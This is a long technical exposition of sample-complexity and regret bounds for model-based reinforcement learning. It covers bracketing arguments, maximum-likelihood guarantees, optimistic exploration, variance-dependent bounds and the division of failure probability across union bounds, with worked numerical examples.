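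Brackets help because the proof only needs to show that no wrong model has a much higher likelihood than the truth, so it only needs upper bounds on the models' likelihoods. If f lies below u, then log f ≤ log u on every sample, including those to which f gives probability zero. We can bracket all possible slip probabilities by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into 10,000 equal parts. For the part that starts at a, u gives a slip the value a + 0.0001 and a normal move the value 1 − a. These values add up to 1.0001, so u is not quite a probability distribution. The model that gives slips probability zero has infinite log loss at a slip, but its upper bracket has a log loss of 9.2.

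Suppose the values of each upper bracket add up to at most 1 + 1/n. If y comes from the true distribution f\*, the ratio u(x, y)/f\*(x, y) has a mean of at most 1 + 1/n, because the f\* in the average cancels the f\* in the denominator. The product of n such ratios has a mean of at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds e/δ with probability at most δ. A union bound over the N brackets then gives, for every f in the class,

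Σ log f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ Σ log f\*(xᵢ, yᵢ) + 1 + log(N/δ).

For the slip model with 10,000 samples and failure probability δ = 0.05, no candidate's total log-likelihood exceeds the true model's by more than 13.2. The argument also covers adaptively collected data, because the bound on each likelihood ratio's mean holds whatever happened before.

### The maximum-likelihood theorem

A learner needs to know both that the true model has nearly the highest likelihood and that the model with the highest likelihood is close to the true one. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, proved the second for reinforcement learning in a form that many later papers use. They credit van de Geer's book for the case of independent data and a 2006 paper by Tong Zhang for the idea behind their extension.

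Let the agent draw each xᵢ from a distribution Dᵢ that may depend on all earlier samples, and let F be a finite class that contains f\*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σᵢ E_{x∼Dᵢ} [ TV( f̂(x, ·), f\*(x, ·) )² ] ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ),

where TV is the total variation distance.

For independent data, the proof is short. Let h² be the mean squared Hellinger distance between a candidate f and the truth. Maximum likelihood can choose f only if its likelihood is at least that of f\*, which means that the product of √(f/f\*) over the samples is at least 1. Each factor has mean Σ √(f·f\*) = 1 − h²/2, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most

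(1 − h²/2)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nh²/2).

The proof concludes with a union bound over F and the fact that total variation distance never exceeds Hellinger distance. The same reasoning gave the fast rate for noiseless classification, where a bad candidate had to avoid every mistake. Taking the square root keeps the ratios manageable, and if a candidate gives probability zero to something that happened, its product is zero.

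With adaptive data, the distance h² is random because each distribution Dᵢ depends on the earlier data. Agarwal and colleagues introduce an imaginary copy of the data. At each step i, they take the real history up to that point and draw a second pair from the same Dᵢ and f\*. Given the real data, the copied pairs are independent of one another, even though the real pairs are not.

Let R(f) be the product of √(f/f\*) over the real data, and R′(f) its average over copies. By independence,

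R′(f) = Π (1 − hᵢ²/2),

where hᵢ² is the mean squared Hellinger distance between f and f\* under Dᵢ. The ratio R(f)/R′(f) has mean 1. Given the first n − 1 samples, the mean of the last factor in R(f) equals the last factor in R′(f), so the two cancel, and the same step removes the other factors one by one. Summed over all candidates, the ratios have mean |F|, so their sum exceeds |F|/δ with probability at most δ. The ratio for f̂ is one term of that sum, however the data led to its choice.

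Since f̂ has the highest likelihood, R(f̂) is at least 1. Therefore Π (1 − hᵢ²/2) is at least δ/|F|, and taking logarithms gives Σ hᵢ² ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ).

For an infinite class, we replace f̂ with the upper end u of its bracket, which can only increase R. If every bracket has total width at most 1/n² at each x, the replacement raises the mean of each factor by at most 1/n, and the bound becomes 2 log(N/δ) + 2. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) instead bounds the regret in log loss by using truncated covers in Hellinger distance, measured on the data.

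The theorem can also apply to whole trajectories. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) bounds the Hellinger distance between the true and learned distributions over complete episodes, then uses this bound to control the error at each layer. The learned model may be wrong both about which state-action pairs occur at a layer and about what follows them. By the triangle inequality, replacing the model's distribution of pairs with the true one at most doubles the Hellinger distance, so the squared error at each layer is at most four times the squared error over the whole trajectory.

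### One million candidate models

Let the class contain one million models, with δ = 0.05 and a target of 0.01 for the mean squared total variation error. The required sample size is

n = 2 log(1,000,000/0.05)/0.01 = 2 · 16.81/0.01 ≈ 3,360.

The average total variation error is then at most 0.1. Increasing the number of candidate models from a million to a trillion would require about 2,760 more samples, and making δ one hundred times smaller would require about 920 more. If y contains the reward as well as the next state, the million candidates could be all combinations of 1,000 reward models and 1,000 dynamics models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* applies the theorem to its joint model and extends the simulation lemma to policies that depend on the whole history.

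The number of states does not appear in the calculation. For the floor with 100 squares, the subset-counting argument requires about 3,600 samples to estimate a single row of the transition table to within 0.1 in total variation. The million-model class needs fewer samples than that for all rows together, but its guarantee covers only the average error over the data and depends on realizability.

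An average error of 0.1 is still too large for planning over 20 steps. To guarantee a value error of at most 1 with the simulation lemma, the agent needs 1.2 million samples, even for a policy that visits the same states as the data.

The bound can also be very loose. For a complete transition table with 100 states and 4 actions, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the table of observed frequencies. Splitting the range of each of the 40,000 probabilities into small intervals gives a set of brackets, and the theorem then requires about 350 million samples for a mean squared error of 0.01. Counting subsets requires 1.6 million samples, spread evenly over the rows, for an error of at most 0.1 in every row of the same table.

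FLAMBE learns a model that is accurate under every policy, so that the agent can later plan for any reward without collecting more data. It assumes that each transition probability is the inner product of d features of the state-action pair and d features of the next state, both unknown. The hard part is collecting data that covers what any policy might visit. In one version, hidden variables generate the next state, and the agent's exploration reaches each hidden variable with at least 1/κ of the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If the agent also picks uniformly among its A actions, the mean squared error under any policy is at most κA times the error on the data. With κ = 20 and A = 4, guaranteeing the same error under every policy therefore takes about 269,000 samples instead of 3,360. The algorithm must also divide the failure probability δ among its fits for different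 rounds and layers. The overall bound for the main version is of order d⁷A⁹H²²/ε¹⁰, so doubling the horizon H multiplies it by about four million.

### Comparing models by test functions

Before FLAMBE, Sun and colleagues rejected wrong models differently. A test function g assigns a number to a state, action, reward and next state. If a model is correct, the average of g on samples from the model should match its average on real data. The misfit of a model is the largest difference between these averages over a class G of tests. Estimating the misfit requires accurate averages for every test at once, so the proof needs uniform convergence over both G and the class M of models. The sample size therefore depends on log(|M||G|/δ).

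Choosing G involves a trade-off. If G contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, the misfit is the sum of absolute differences between the two distributions, averaged over the data, and it detects any wrong model. But when the next state is a camera image, uniform convergence fails for this class because a function in G can memorise the data, as a predictor can, and make even the true model look completely wrong.

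Sun and colleagues avoid this by adapting the Scheffé tournament, a method from density estimation. It tells two models apart by testing the set of outcomes to which the first gives a higher probability than the second. One million models form about 500 billion pairs, each with its own test, but the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. For the simplest version of the method, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 6,100 samples are enough for an average total variation error of 0.1 on the inputs in the data. This is less than twice the number for maximum likelihood.

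Neither method removes the need to explore. Sun and colleagues prove that, even with a realizable class of A^(H−1) models, some environments require on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes. With A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, A^(H−1) is about 275 billion, but the logarithm of the class size is only 26, so the difficulty lies in exploration, as in the search for the charging station.

The witness rank measures how hard this exploration is. It is based on a matrix with a row and a column for each model, where the entry in row M and column M′ is the misfit of M′ on states that the best policy for M visits. If the matrix has rank W, then W of its rows are enough to detect every wrong model, since a column that is zero in all those rows is zero everywhere. The full definition takes the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries are at least κ times the error in predicted values and at most the misfit,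 for some κ between 0 and 1.

The algorithm repeatedly picks the remaining model with the highest predicted value and tries its policy. If the policy earns about as much as predicted, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it finds a layer where the model is wrong, collects data there and eliminates every model with a large misfit. It needs on the order of H³W²A/(κ²ε²) episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

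This approach can need exponentially fewer episodes than methods that use the state only through candidate value functions or policies. In some environments whose state consists of H variables, each depending on one variable at the previous step, those methods need on the order of 2^H episodes, while a model-based method needs only a polynomial number. The advantage appears only at long horizons. With 20 steps, 20 variables that take four values each, and two actions, the general polynomial bound is about 7 · 10¹⁶ at ε = 1 before constants, whereas 2²⁰ is about one million.

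### Optimistic maximum likelihood

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) combines maximum likelihood with the optimism of these exploration methods. Its algorithm keeps every model whose total log-likelihood is within β of the maximum. In each round it picks the remaining model with the highest optimal value, collects episodes with policies based on that model's optimal policy, and updates the set.

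For T episodes, they set β = c·log(T·N(1/T)/δ), where c is a constant and N is the bracketing number of the distributions over whole episodes. They model whole episodes because the agent may see only part of the state, and the next observation can then depend on the entire history. They measure each bracket's width under the policy that makes it widest.

The bracket argument above explains the choice of β. No model's log-likelihood exceeds the true model's by more than about log(N/δ), so the true model stays in the set. A second lemma shows that every model in the set fits past data well, with summed squared total variation errors of order β. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) gives explicit constants for single transitions. Let n be the number of samples and let b = log(N/δ), where N is computed for brackets no wider than 1/n divided by the number of outcomes. Keeping every model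 whose log-likelihood is within 7b of the best then retains the true model and limits the summed squared Hellinger distance to 28b. For a finite class, 4b and 22b replace 7b and 28b.

With one million candidate models, the true model's log-likelihood is at most 16.8 below the highest among them, with probability at least 0.95. Suppose a move north succeeds with probability 0.8 and a candidate model predicts 0.7. Each attempt lowers that model's log-likelihood relative to the true model's by 0.026 on average, so the gap reaches 16.8 after about 650 attempts. A model that is wrong only about the east corridor has the same log-likelihood as the true model until the robot goes there.

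The last part of the proof is an eluder-type condition, under which models that fit past data well cannot keep making large errors on new policies. If the condition holds with dimension d and the number of exploration policies per round is constant, the total loss of the optimistic policies over K rounds is typically of order H√(dβK). This total equals the regret only if the algorithm explores with the optimistic policies themselves.

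The condition covers problems with low witness rank, for which Liu and colleagues reduce the earlier sample size by a factor of W. It also covers many partially observable problems. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same two likelihood lemmas for games in which the opponent responds to the learner.

### Bounds that shrink with the variance

The factor of H in this bound comes from the proof. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, analyse essentially the same algorithm for fully observed states and known rewards, and nearly eliminate the horizon. They assume that the total reward of an episode is at most 1 and that all layers share one dynamics function from a class P. Apart from constants, the regret over K episodes is at most

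√( d·Λ·Σₖ Varₖ ) + d·Λ, with Λ = log(KH|P|/δ) · log(KH).

Here Varₖ is the variance of the total reward under the policy of episode k, and d is a version of the eluder dimension.

A bound that depends on the variance of returns, as this one does, is called a second-order bound. A first-order bound depends on the value of the best policy instead, and it follows from the second-order bound because the variance of a total between 0 and 1 is at most its mean. If every policy earns a total reward of 1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.0099, and the first term is one fifth of what it would be if the two totals were equally likely. If the dynamics are deterministic, the first term disappears and the regret grows only logarithmically with K, even if the agent does not know in advance that they are deterministic.

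The key inequality concerns the means of two distributions f and g on the interval from 0 to 1:

|mean of f − mean of g| ≤ 4√( Var(f)·D ) + 5D, where D = Σ (f − g)²/(f + g).

The triangular discrimination D is within a constant factor of the squared Hellinger distance. Total variation distance alone gives a limit of √(D/2). With D = 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, that limit is 0.0071, while the new inequality gives 0.0009.

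The standard method bounds the model's error at each of the KH steps by a total variation distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these distances is at most √(KH) times the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound on the total error therefore keeps a factor of √H, which is about 45 for episodes of 2,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues bound each error by the square root of a variance times a squared Hellinger distance, plus a smaller term. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now gives the square root of the summed variances times the square root of the summed squared distances. Neither sum grows with H, except through logarithms:

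- As in the variance argument for finite state spaces, the variances over an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the total reward, which is here at most ¼.
- The likelihood argument and the eluder dimension limit the summed squared Hellinger distances to about d·log(K|P|/δ), apart from a logarithm, over all KH transitions together.

In the full proof, the variances are those of the model's value function rather than the true one, and relating the two variances requires bounding successively higher moments of the difference between the value functions. The limit on the Hellinger distances also fails in about d·log(K|P|/δ) episodes, but the loss in each is at most 1.

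The first assumption, that the rewards in an episode sum to at most 1, permits a single large reward, such as 1 for reaching a charging station and 0 for everything else. If rewards can reach 1 at every step, dividing them by H satisfies the assumption, but the regret in the original units is then H times as large. The second assumption is that all steps share the same dynamics. Without it, each step has its own transition function, so the logarithm of the number of models is H·log|P| instead of log|P|, which puts a factor of H back under the square root.

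For offline data with K trajectories and a finite class, not even log H remains. The gap between the learned policy and a comparison policy is of order

√( C·Var·log(|P|/δ)/K ) + C·log(|P|/δ)/K,

where Var is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward and C measures how well the data cover that policy. With one million models, 10,000 trajectories and C = 10, the two terms before constants are 0.065 and 0.017 at the largest possible variance. With zero variance, only the second remains. But C can be much larger. If the data spread evenly over the robot's 1,000 state-action pairs at every layer, the general guarantee is only C ≤ 2,000.

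This generality leads to a larger coefficient in finite state spaces, where the first term of the online bound is of order S^1.5·A·√(Σ Varₖ). For 100 states and 4 actions, the coefficient is 4,000, compared with 20 for the best possible worst-case rate, √(SAK). Wang and colleagues also note that their algorithms are not computationally tractable and that the approach does not cover linear Markov decision processes.

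Bakhtiari and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension of logistic models grows exponentially, and this growth can also cancel the benefit of low variance. They name the bounds in *The Benefits of Being Distributional* among those affected. The online bound of Wang and colleagues depends on the same kind of dimension, so the same objection applies to it.

### Removing the last logarithm

Researchers have since extended these results to other settings. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) obtains nearly horizon-free, second-order bounds in continuous time, again without estimating variances. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives similar guarantees for learning from demonstrations. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) studies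 problems with finitely many states and actions but no final step. It gives the first algorithm for this setting that matches the best worst-case rate and also improves when the variance is low. It also proves that some guarantees require prior knowledge. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) addresses linear problems whose dynamics change from one time step to the next.

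For finite state spaces with shared dynamics and a total reward of at most 1, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed all dependence on the horizon from the regret bound while keeping the best possible leading term. Earlier bounds still had a factor of log H, which came from a union bound. The dynamics are the same at every layer, but the optimal value function changes because less reward remains to be collected later in the episode. The estimated transitions must therefore be accurate for H different value functions, which adds the factor of log H. Estimating the whole row of transition probabilities accurately avoids this factor but adds a factor of S.

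Zhou and colleagues use the fact that a state's optimal value never rises as the end of the episode approaches. If values are rounded down to multiples of 0.01, each state's value can drop at most 100 times. With 100 states, that allows at most 100 · 100 = 10,000 drops, so at most 10,001 different rounded value functions occur in an episode of any length H. A union bound over them therefore does not involve H.

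Rounding can increase the variance by moving nearly equal values further apart. If half the next states have value 0.0199 and half have 0.0201, rounding them down to 0.01 and 0.02 multiplies the variance by 2,500. The proof therefore rounds only values far from the mean and controls the others separately.

The table shows the values of this bound and two earlier ones that Zhou and colleagues list, for 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, leaving out constants and other logarithms. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, and the last column gives the number of episodes after which the bound on average loss per episode falls below 1.

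| Regret bound | Value for K episodes | Informative after |
|---|---|---|
| √(SAK·log H) + S²A·log H | 35√K + 120,000 | 130,000 episodes |
| √(S⁹A³K) | 8 · 10⁹ √K | 6 · 10¹⁹ episodes |
| √(SAK) + S⁸A³ (2026) | 20√K + 6 · 10¹⁷ | 6 · 10¹⁷ episodes |

The 2026 bound has the smallest leading term, but at this horizon it falls below the first bound only after more than 10³³ episodes.

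## Dividing the failure probability across layers and dependent events, 2014 to 2022

The factor of log H that Zhou and colleagues removed came from a union bound over H value functions. Most complete proofs need several union bounds. An algorithm that learns a reward model and a dynamics model for each layer relies on 2H accurate fits, and often on having visited enough states. The final theorem has a single failure probability δ, which the proof must divide among all these guarantees. The good event is that none of them fails.

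### Adding up failures

Let B₁, …, B_m be the events that the separate guarantees fail, with P(Bᵢ) ≤ δᵢ. The expected number of failures is Σ P(Bᵢ). Since the number of failures is at least 1 whenever anything fails, the probability of any failure is at most its expected value:

P( at least one failure ) ≤ Σ δᵢ.

This is the union bound, and it allows unequal shares. If guarantee i needs cᵢ·log(1/δᵢ) samples on top of a fixed number, the total is smallest when δᵢ is proportional to cᵢ. Suppose each unit of log(1/δ) requires 3,200 samples for a reward model and 32,000 for a dynamics model. Compared with giving each model the full δ, splitting it equally adds about 24,400 samples, while giving the dynamics model ten elevenths of it adds 10,700. If both classes are as large as the 20-feature class, the two fits need about 4.2 million samples with either split, so equal shares increase the total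 by only 0.3%.

An algorithm that may run for any number of rounds cannot give each round an equal share. It can give round t the share

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²),

because the numbers 1/t² add up to π²/6. The logarithm in the sample size then becomes log(1/δ) + 2 log t + 0.5. To estimate one average reward to within 0.1 with δ = 0.05, the robot needs 670 samples in round 100. If it had known in advance that there would be exactly 100 rounds, 415 samples in each would have been enough.

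The confidence sets of Osband and Van Roy use such a split. Their squared radius contains the term √(8σ² log(4t²/δ)), which comes from a bound on the noise at step t. The noise exceeds √(2σ² log(4t²/δ)) with probability at most δ/(2t²), and these bounds sum to about 0.82δ over all steps. The martingale bound over the cover uses another δ, so each confidence set fails with probability at most 2δ.

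For a single running average, a proof can reduce the amount that splitting δ over time adds to the logarithm by grouping the sample sizes into blocks that double in length. A maximal inequality covers all sample sizes in a block at once, so only the blocks need their own shares of δ. A million samples fill about 20 blocks, and the addition to the logarithm falls from 28 to about 6.5. Ville's inequality, used above for least squares, does not require splitting δ over time.

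### Conditioning on earlier success

An agent that learns one layer at a time uses its models of the earlier layers to reach the next one. The guarantee for layer h may therefore hold only if the earlier layers succeeded. Suppose that, given success in all earlier layers, layer h fails with probability at most δₕ. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives

P( all layers succeed ) ≥ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ⋯ (1 − δ_H) ≥ 1 − Σ δₕ.

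The second inequality follows by multiplying out one factor at a time, since (1 − a)(1 − b) is at least 1 − a − b. We can also get the sum directly by adding the probabilities that each layer is the first to fail, since only one layer can be first and layer h is first with probability at most δₕ. With 20 layers and δₕ = 0.0025, the product is 0.9512 and the sum gives 0.95, so the simpler form loses little.

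The difficulty lies in proving the conditional bounds. Most concentration inequalities bound P(B), the probability that a guarantee fails, without any condition. If G is the event that earlier steps succeeded, then

P(B | G) = P(B and G)/P(G) ≤ P(B)/P(G).

When P(G) is 0.95, conditioning on G raises the failure probability by at most about 5%. When G is rare, conditioning on it can raise the probability by a large factor. In the coin-toss example with 1,000 arbitrary candidates and 185 samples, a particular candidate has an average loss below 0.4 with probability about 1 in 400. If we condition on ERM choosing that candidate, which happens with probability about 1 in 1,000, the probability rises to about 9 in 10.

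Conditioning can also make independent samples dependent. Suppose the robot observes two independent rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let G be the event that their average is within 0.1 of the true mean. Given G, one reward is 0 and the other is 1, so the first reward determines the second. A proof that assumes G and then applies Hoeffding's inequality for independent variables to the same two rewards is therefore invalid, even though G only requires the average to be accurate.

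A proof can often avoid conditioning on G by bounding P(B and G), which is never larger than P(B), and adding the probability that G fails. This works whenever the guarantee is meaningful whether or not G holds.

If layer h needs the output of earlier layers, the agent can fix its models of those layers and then collect fresh samples for layer h. Given any history, the new samples are independent draws, and the guarantee for layer h fails with probability at most δₕ. The same bound holds after averaging over the histories in which the earlier layers succeeded. Because each episode provides data for only one layer, this method can multiply the number of episodes by H.

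Reusing data requires a stronger inequality. If earlier steps influence only the choice of inputs, a martingale bound is enough. If they also influence the function in the bound, the proof needs a uniform bound, such as the one Jin and colleagues used for value functions.

### Learning a contextual decision process layer by layer

Levy and Mansour (2022), in *Learning Efficiently Function Approximation for Contextual MDP*, combine several of these arguments. They study environments in which the agent observes a context, such as a patient's age and medical history, before each episode. The contexts are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and there may be so many that the agent never sees one twice. In the hardest version, the rewards and dynamics are both unknown and both depend on the context.

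Each layer has its own finite set of states, and S here is the total number of states across all layers. For each layer, the agent fits a reward function and a dynamics function, both of which take the context as an input. Of the two function classes, only the one for dynamics must contain the true function.

At layer h, the agent already has a dynamics model for the earlier layers. For any context, it can use this model to compute the policy most likely to reach a given state. The algorithm ignores a state unless, in at least a fraction γ of contexts, some policy reaches it with probability at least β according to the model. The agent estimates this fraction from a separate sample of contexts.

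The agent then runs T_h rounds. In each, it randomly picks one of the remaining states and an action, then observes a new context. If the chosen state is reachable with probability at least β in this context, the agent runs the policy for that state. If it arrives there, it takes the chosen action and records the reward and the next state. ERM then fits the two functions. For the dynamics, each transition gives one example per possible next state, labeled 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others.

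The analysis uses four good events. With δ₁ = δ/(8H), their failure probabilities over all layers are as follows.

| Event | What it guarantees | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The estimated share of contexts in which a state is reachable is within γ/4 of the truth, for every state | δ/8 |
| G2 | Each layer has enough samples | δ/8 + ε/10 |
| G3 | The dynamics function of each layer has a mean squared error of at most ε_P | δ/8 |
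| G4 | The reward function of each layer has a mean squared error of at most ε_R above the best in its class | δ/8 |

G1 needs only Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over states. G3 and G4 follow from uniform convergence once the samples have been collected. Conditioning on the sample count is harmless here because the count depends on which episodes reached their target, not on the reward or next state that followed. In the earlier example of a robot that abandons a move after a reward of 0, the count did depend on the rewards.

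Levy and Mansour condition the reward guarantee for layer h on the sample counts of all layers, including later ones. Those later counts depend on the dynamics model of layer h. The agent fits that model and the layer's reward model to the same episodes, so if rewards and next states are correlated, the conditioning could bias the reward samples. Checking the events in the order in which the algorithm produces them avoids this problem and leaves the total failure probability unchanged.

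### Why the dynamics error appears in a failure probability

The agent can collect samples at layer h only if its policies reach their targets in the real environment, and it computes those policies from its dynamics model. Given G1 and success in all earlier layers, Levy and Mansour bound the probability that layer h has too few samples by

δ₁ + ε_P·S²A/ρ².

The first term covers the chance that too few episodes succeed. The second arises because the mean squared error of ε_P that ERM provides is an average over contexts, states, actions and next states, so some contexts may have much larger errors. By Markov's inequality, the error is at least ρ on a share of at most ε_P/ρ². Summing over next states, states and actions in the earlier layers gives the bound on the share of contexts for which the model is inaccurate somewhere. In every other context, a state that is reachable with probability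 β in the model is reachable with probability at least β/2 in reality.

Adding up the first failures over all layers gives 2δ₁H + ε_P·S²AH/ρ² for G2 and G3 together. To make the second term small, Levy and Mansour must choose ε_P small compared with ρ². They set

γ = β = ε/(20SH),  ρ = β/(16SH),  ε_P = ε³/(1,024,000·AS⁶H⁵),

where ε is the permitted loss in value. The second term is then exactly ε/10. The total failure probability is δ/2 + ε/10, and their theorem allows twice as much, δ + ε/5.

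In a small problem with five layers of ten states (S = 50, H = 5, A = 4 and ε = 0.5), γ and β are both 0.0001, and ε_P is about 6 · 10⁻²². The second term is 0.01 per layer and 0.05 in total, and lowering δ does not reduce it. Making it 100 times smaller requires an ε_P 100 times smaller, and therefore 10,000 times as many samples, because the sample size in this proof grows as 1/ε_P². Making a failure probability from Hoeffding's inequality 100 times smaller would add only 4.6 to the logarithm in the sample size.

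The term is absent when the dynamics do not depend on the context. The agent can then estimate a single transition table by counting, and each row is accurate except with exponentially small probability. Levy and Mansour prove a guarantee for this case with failure probability δ alone.

### The final sample size

Under G1, an episode for layer h produces a useful sample with probability at least γβ/(2S), unless its context is one of the inaccurate ones. A Chernoff bound on the number of successes leads to

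T_h = (8S/(γβ)) · ( log(1/δ₁) + 2·max(N_P, N_R) ),

where N_P and N_R are the numbers of samples that ERM needs for the dynamics and the rewards. Let d be the largest pseudo-dimension of the function classes. Uniform convergence gives an N_P of order (d·log(1/ε_P) + log(H/δ))/ε_P². Inserting the chosen parameters and adding up the H layers gives a total of order

(A²S¹⁵H¹³/ε⁸) · ( d·log(AS⁶H⁵/ε³) + log(H/δ) )

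episodes. For the small problem above, this is about 10⁵⁴ episodes, counting the constants in T_h and ε_P but not the factor in the second bracket. The theorem shows that the number of episodes is polynomial and does not depend on the number of contexts, but it says nothing useful about practical sample sizes. The lower bounds that Levy and Mansour mention are only of order d/ε² and SA/ε², apart from logarithms. The second of these is 800 for the same problem.

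Part of the gap comes from using the slow rate for the dynamics. The assumptions include realizability for the dynamics, meaning that the model class contains the true dynamics, so the Bernstein argument applies and N_P can grow as 1/ε_P instead of 1/ε_P². The dynamics part of the total then falls to order AS⁹H⁸/ε⁵, or about 10³³ episodes in the example, ignoring the remaining constants. The reward part, where the class need not contain the true rewards, is still of order A²S⁵H⁹/ε⁸, which is smaller in this example but dominates when ε is small enough.

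Levy and Mansour also state a smaller bound, of order A²S¹¹H⁹/ε⁶, for fits that minimise absolute instead of squared loss, but it relies on an assumption that is hard to satisfy. If a next state occurs with probability 0.3, a prediction f has an expected absolute loss of 0.3(1 − f) + 0.7f, which is smallest at f = 0. Minimising absolute loss on labels of 0 and 1 therefore leads away from the true probability, even with unlimited data, whereas expected squared loss is smallest at f = 0.3.

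### One bad context or thousands

For G2, the quantity ε_P·S²A/ρ² bounds the probability that one new context is inaccurate. Each of the T_h episodes has its own context, but the proof appears to count this probability only once for the whole layer, which is an easy mistake to make in proofs of this type.

In the small problem, up to 1% of contexts may be inaccurate, but a state reachable in only 0.01% of contexts can qualify for sampling. The qualifying states could therefore be reachable only in inaccurate contexts. If the agent's policies never reach their targets in those contexts, layer h gets no samples, and the failure probability is 1 instead of 0.01.

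A union bound over episodes does not help because it multiplies the term by T_h, which grows as 1/ε_P². Making ε_P smaller would therefore increase the product.

We can repair the proof by accounting for the inaccurate contexts in each episode's success rate. Dividing ε_P by 8S (400 here) reduces their share to at most γ/4. Under G1, a qualifying state is reachable in at least a share γ/2 of contexts, so at least half of those contexts are accurate. Each episode then has a known minimum chance of success, and the Chernoff bound applies to all T_h episodes together. The term ε/10 disappears from the failure probability, so lowering δ works as usual. If we take the bound on the share of inaccurate contexts as given, the repaired sample size is larger by a factor of 64S² at the slow rate, or 8S at the fast rate, and is still polynomial.

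The same confusion can arise wherever an average guarantee is applied to repeated samples. A statement that holds for 99% of contexts fails in about 10 of 1,000 episodes, while one that holds for all contexts at once with probability 0.99 most likely never fails.

### Four other ways to divide δ

Osband and Van Roy's analysis of posterior sampling requires that, in each episode, the true and sampled reward functions lie in the confidence set for rewards, and the true and sampled dynamics functions lie in the confidence set for dynamics. Each true function falls outside its set with probability at most 2δ, and so does each sampled function, because it has the same distribution. The probability that any of the four falls outside its set is therefore at most 8δ, which equals 1/T when δ = 1/(8T).

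They do not need a union bound over episodes because their theorem bounds expected regret, where an episode's failure probability multiplies only the loss in that episode. In the theorem, conditioning on a good event multiplies the expected value of K\*, the sensitivity of future value to the next state, by 1 + 1/(T − 1). This factor equals 1/(1 − 1/T), the largest inflation that a good event of probability 1 − 1/T can cause. After T = 100,000 steps, the inflation is 0.001%.

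A proof about every episode cannot average failures in this way. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) design algorithms that output a certificate before each episode, which is a bound on how far the next policy could be from optimal. A doctor could then intervene if the bound is too large for a particular patient. If each certificate on its own had a failure probability of 5%, about 50 of every 1,000 could be wrong. Dann and colleagues instead guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, every certificate is correct over an unlimited number of episodes.

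For finite state spaces, their proof has seven types of failure event and gives each individual event the share

δ′ = δ/(5SAH + 4SA + 4S²A).

With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the denominator is 201,600. Most of it comes from the last term, which is proportional to the number of transition probabilities. That term has no factor of H because all steps share the same dynamics, but the first term does because quantities that involve the value function still differ between steps.

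Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) rely on induction over layers in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. Their agent sees rich observations, such as images, each of which comes from exactly one of a small number of hidden states. The agent must learn a decoder that recovers the hidden state.

At each layer, the agent predicts from the new observation which state-action pair came before it. The previous state is hidden, so the previous layer's decoder supplies the training labels. With perfect labels, least squares recovers the probability of each preceding state-action pair, given the current hidden state. If these probabilities differ enough between hidden states, clustering the predictions separates the states. When transitions are deterministic, no two hidden states share a preceding state-action pair, so the separation is as large as possible.

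Decoding errors at one layer become wrong labels at the next. Giving each layer a failure probability of δ/H keeps the total at most δ, but it does not by itself stop these errors from growing. Clustering helps because a prediction closer to the right cluster than to any other still gives the right state, so a small regression error does not reach the next layer. But regression is accurate only on average, so some observations may still end up in the wrong cluster. An induction over layers must therefore track both the probability that an earlier layer failed and the share of observations that a successful layer may still decode wrongly.

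FLAMBE repeats its maximum-likelihood fits in each layer over many rounds. With 20 layers and 1,000 rounds, there would be 20,000 fits, each with a failure probability of δ/20,000. In the example with one million candidate models, the sample size for one fit would rise from about 3,360 to 5,340. If the agent keeps adding to one dataset for each layer, the failure probability doesn't need to be divided across rounds. The likelihood ratio in that proof, divided by its average over imaginary copies of the data, is a non-negative martingale, so Ville's inequality covers every round at once. The failure probability then needs to be divided only among the 20 layers, and about 3,960 samples are enough.

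### What the split costs

In the covering-number example with 20 features, a single guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 required about 381,000 samples. Now suppose there are ten layers, each with three events: enough samples, accurate dynamics and accurate rewards. Each event gets δ/30, and the requirement becomes

n = 3,200 · ( 115.4 + log(60/0.05) ) ≈ 392,000.

The increase is only 3% because the logarithm of the covering number is much larger than log 30. With a smaller class, log 30 would increase the total by a larger percentage.

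| Setting | Log of class size | Number of events | Samples relative to a single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with 20 features | 115 | 30 | 1.03 times |
| One million dynamics models | 13.8 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| Finite-state events of Dann and colleagues | 0 | 201,600 | 5.1 times |

The last row includes only the factor log(1/δ′), with no function class to choose from. Even there, ten times as many events would increase the factor by only 15%.

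The powers of H in sample bounds come from the accuracy each fit needs and from collecting separate episodes for each layer, not from dividing δ. Suppose the horizon doubles from 10 to 20 layers. In the 20-feature example, dividing δ among twice as many events adds about 2,200 samples to each fit, or 0.6%. But by the simulation lemma, reward errors must be half as large, which takes four times as many samples at the fast rate, and dynamics errors must be a quarter as large, which takes sixteen times as many. If the agent collects separate episodes for each layer, the total doubles again.

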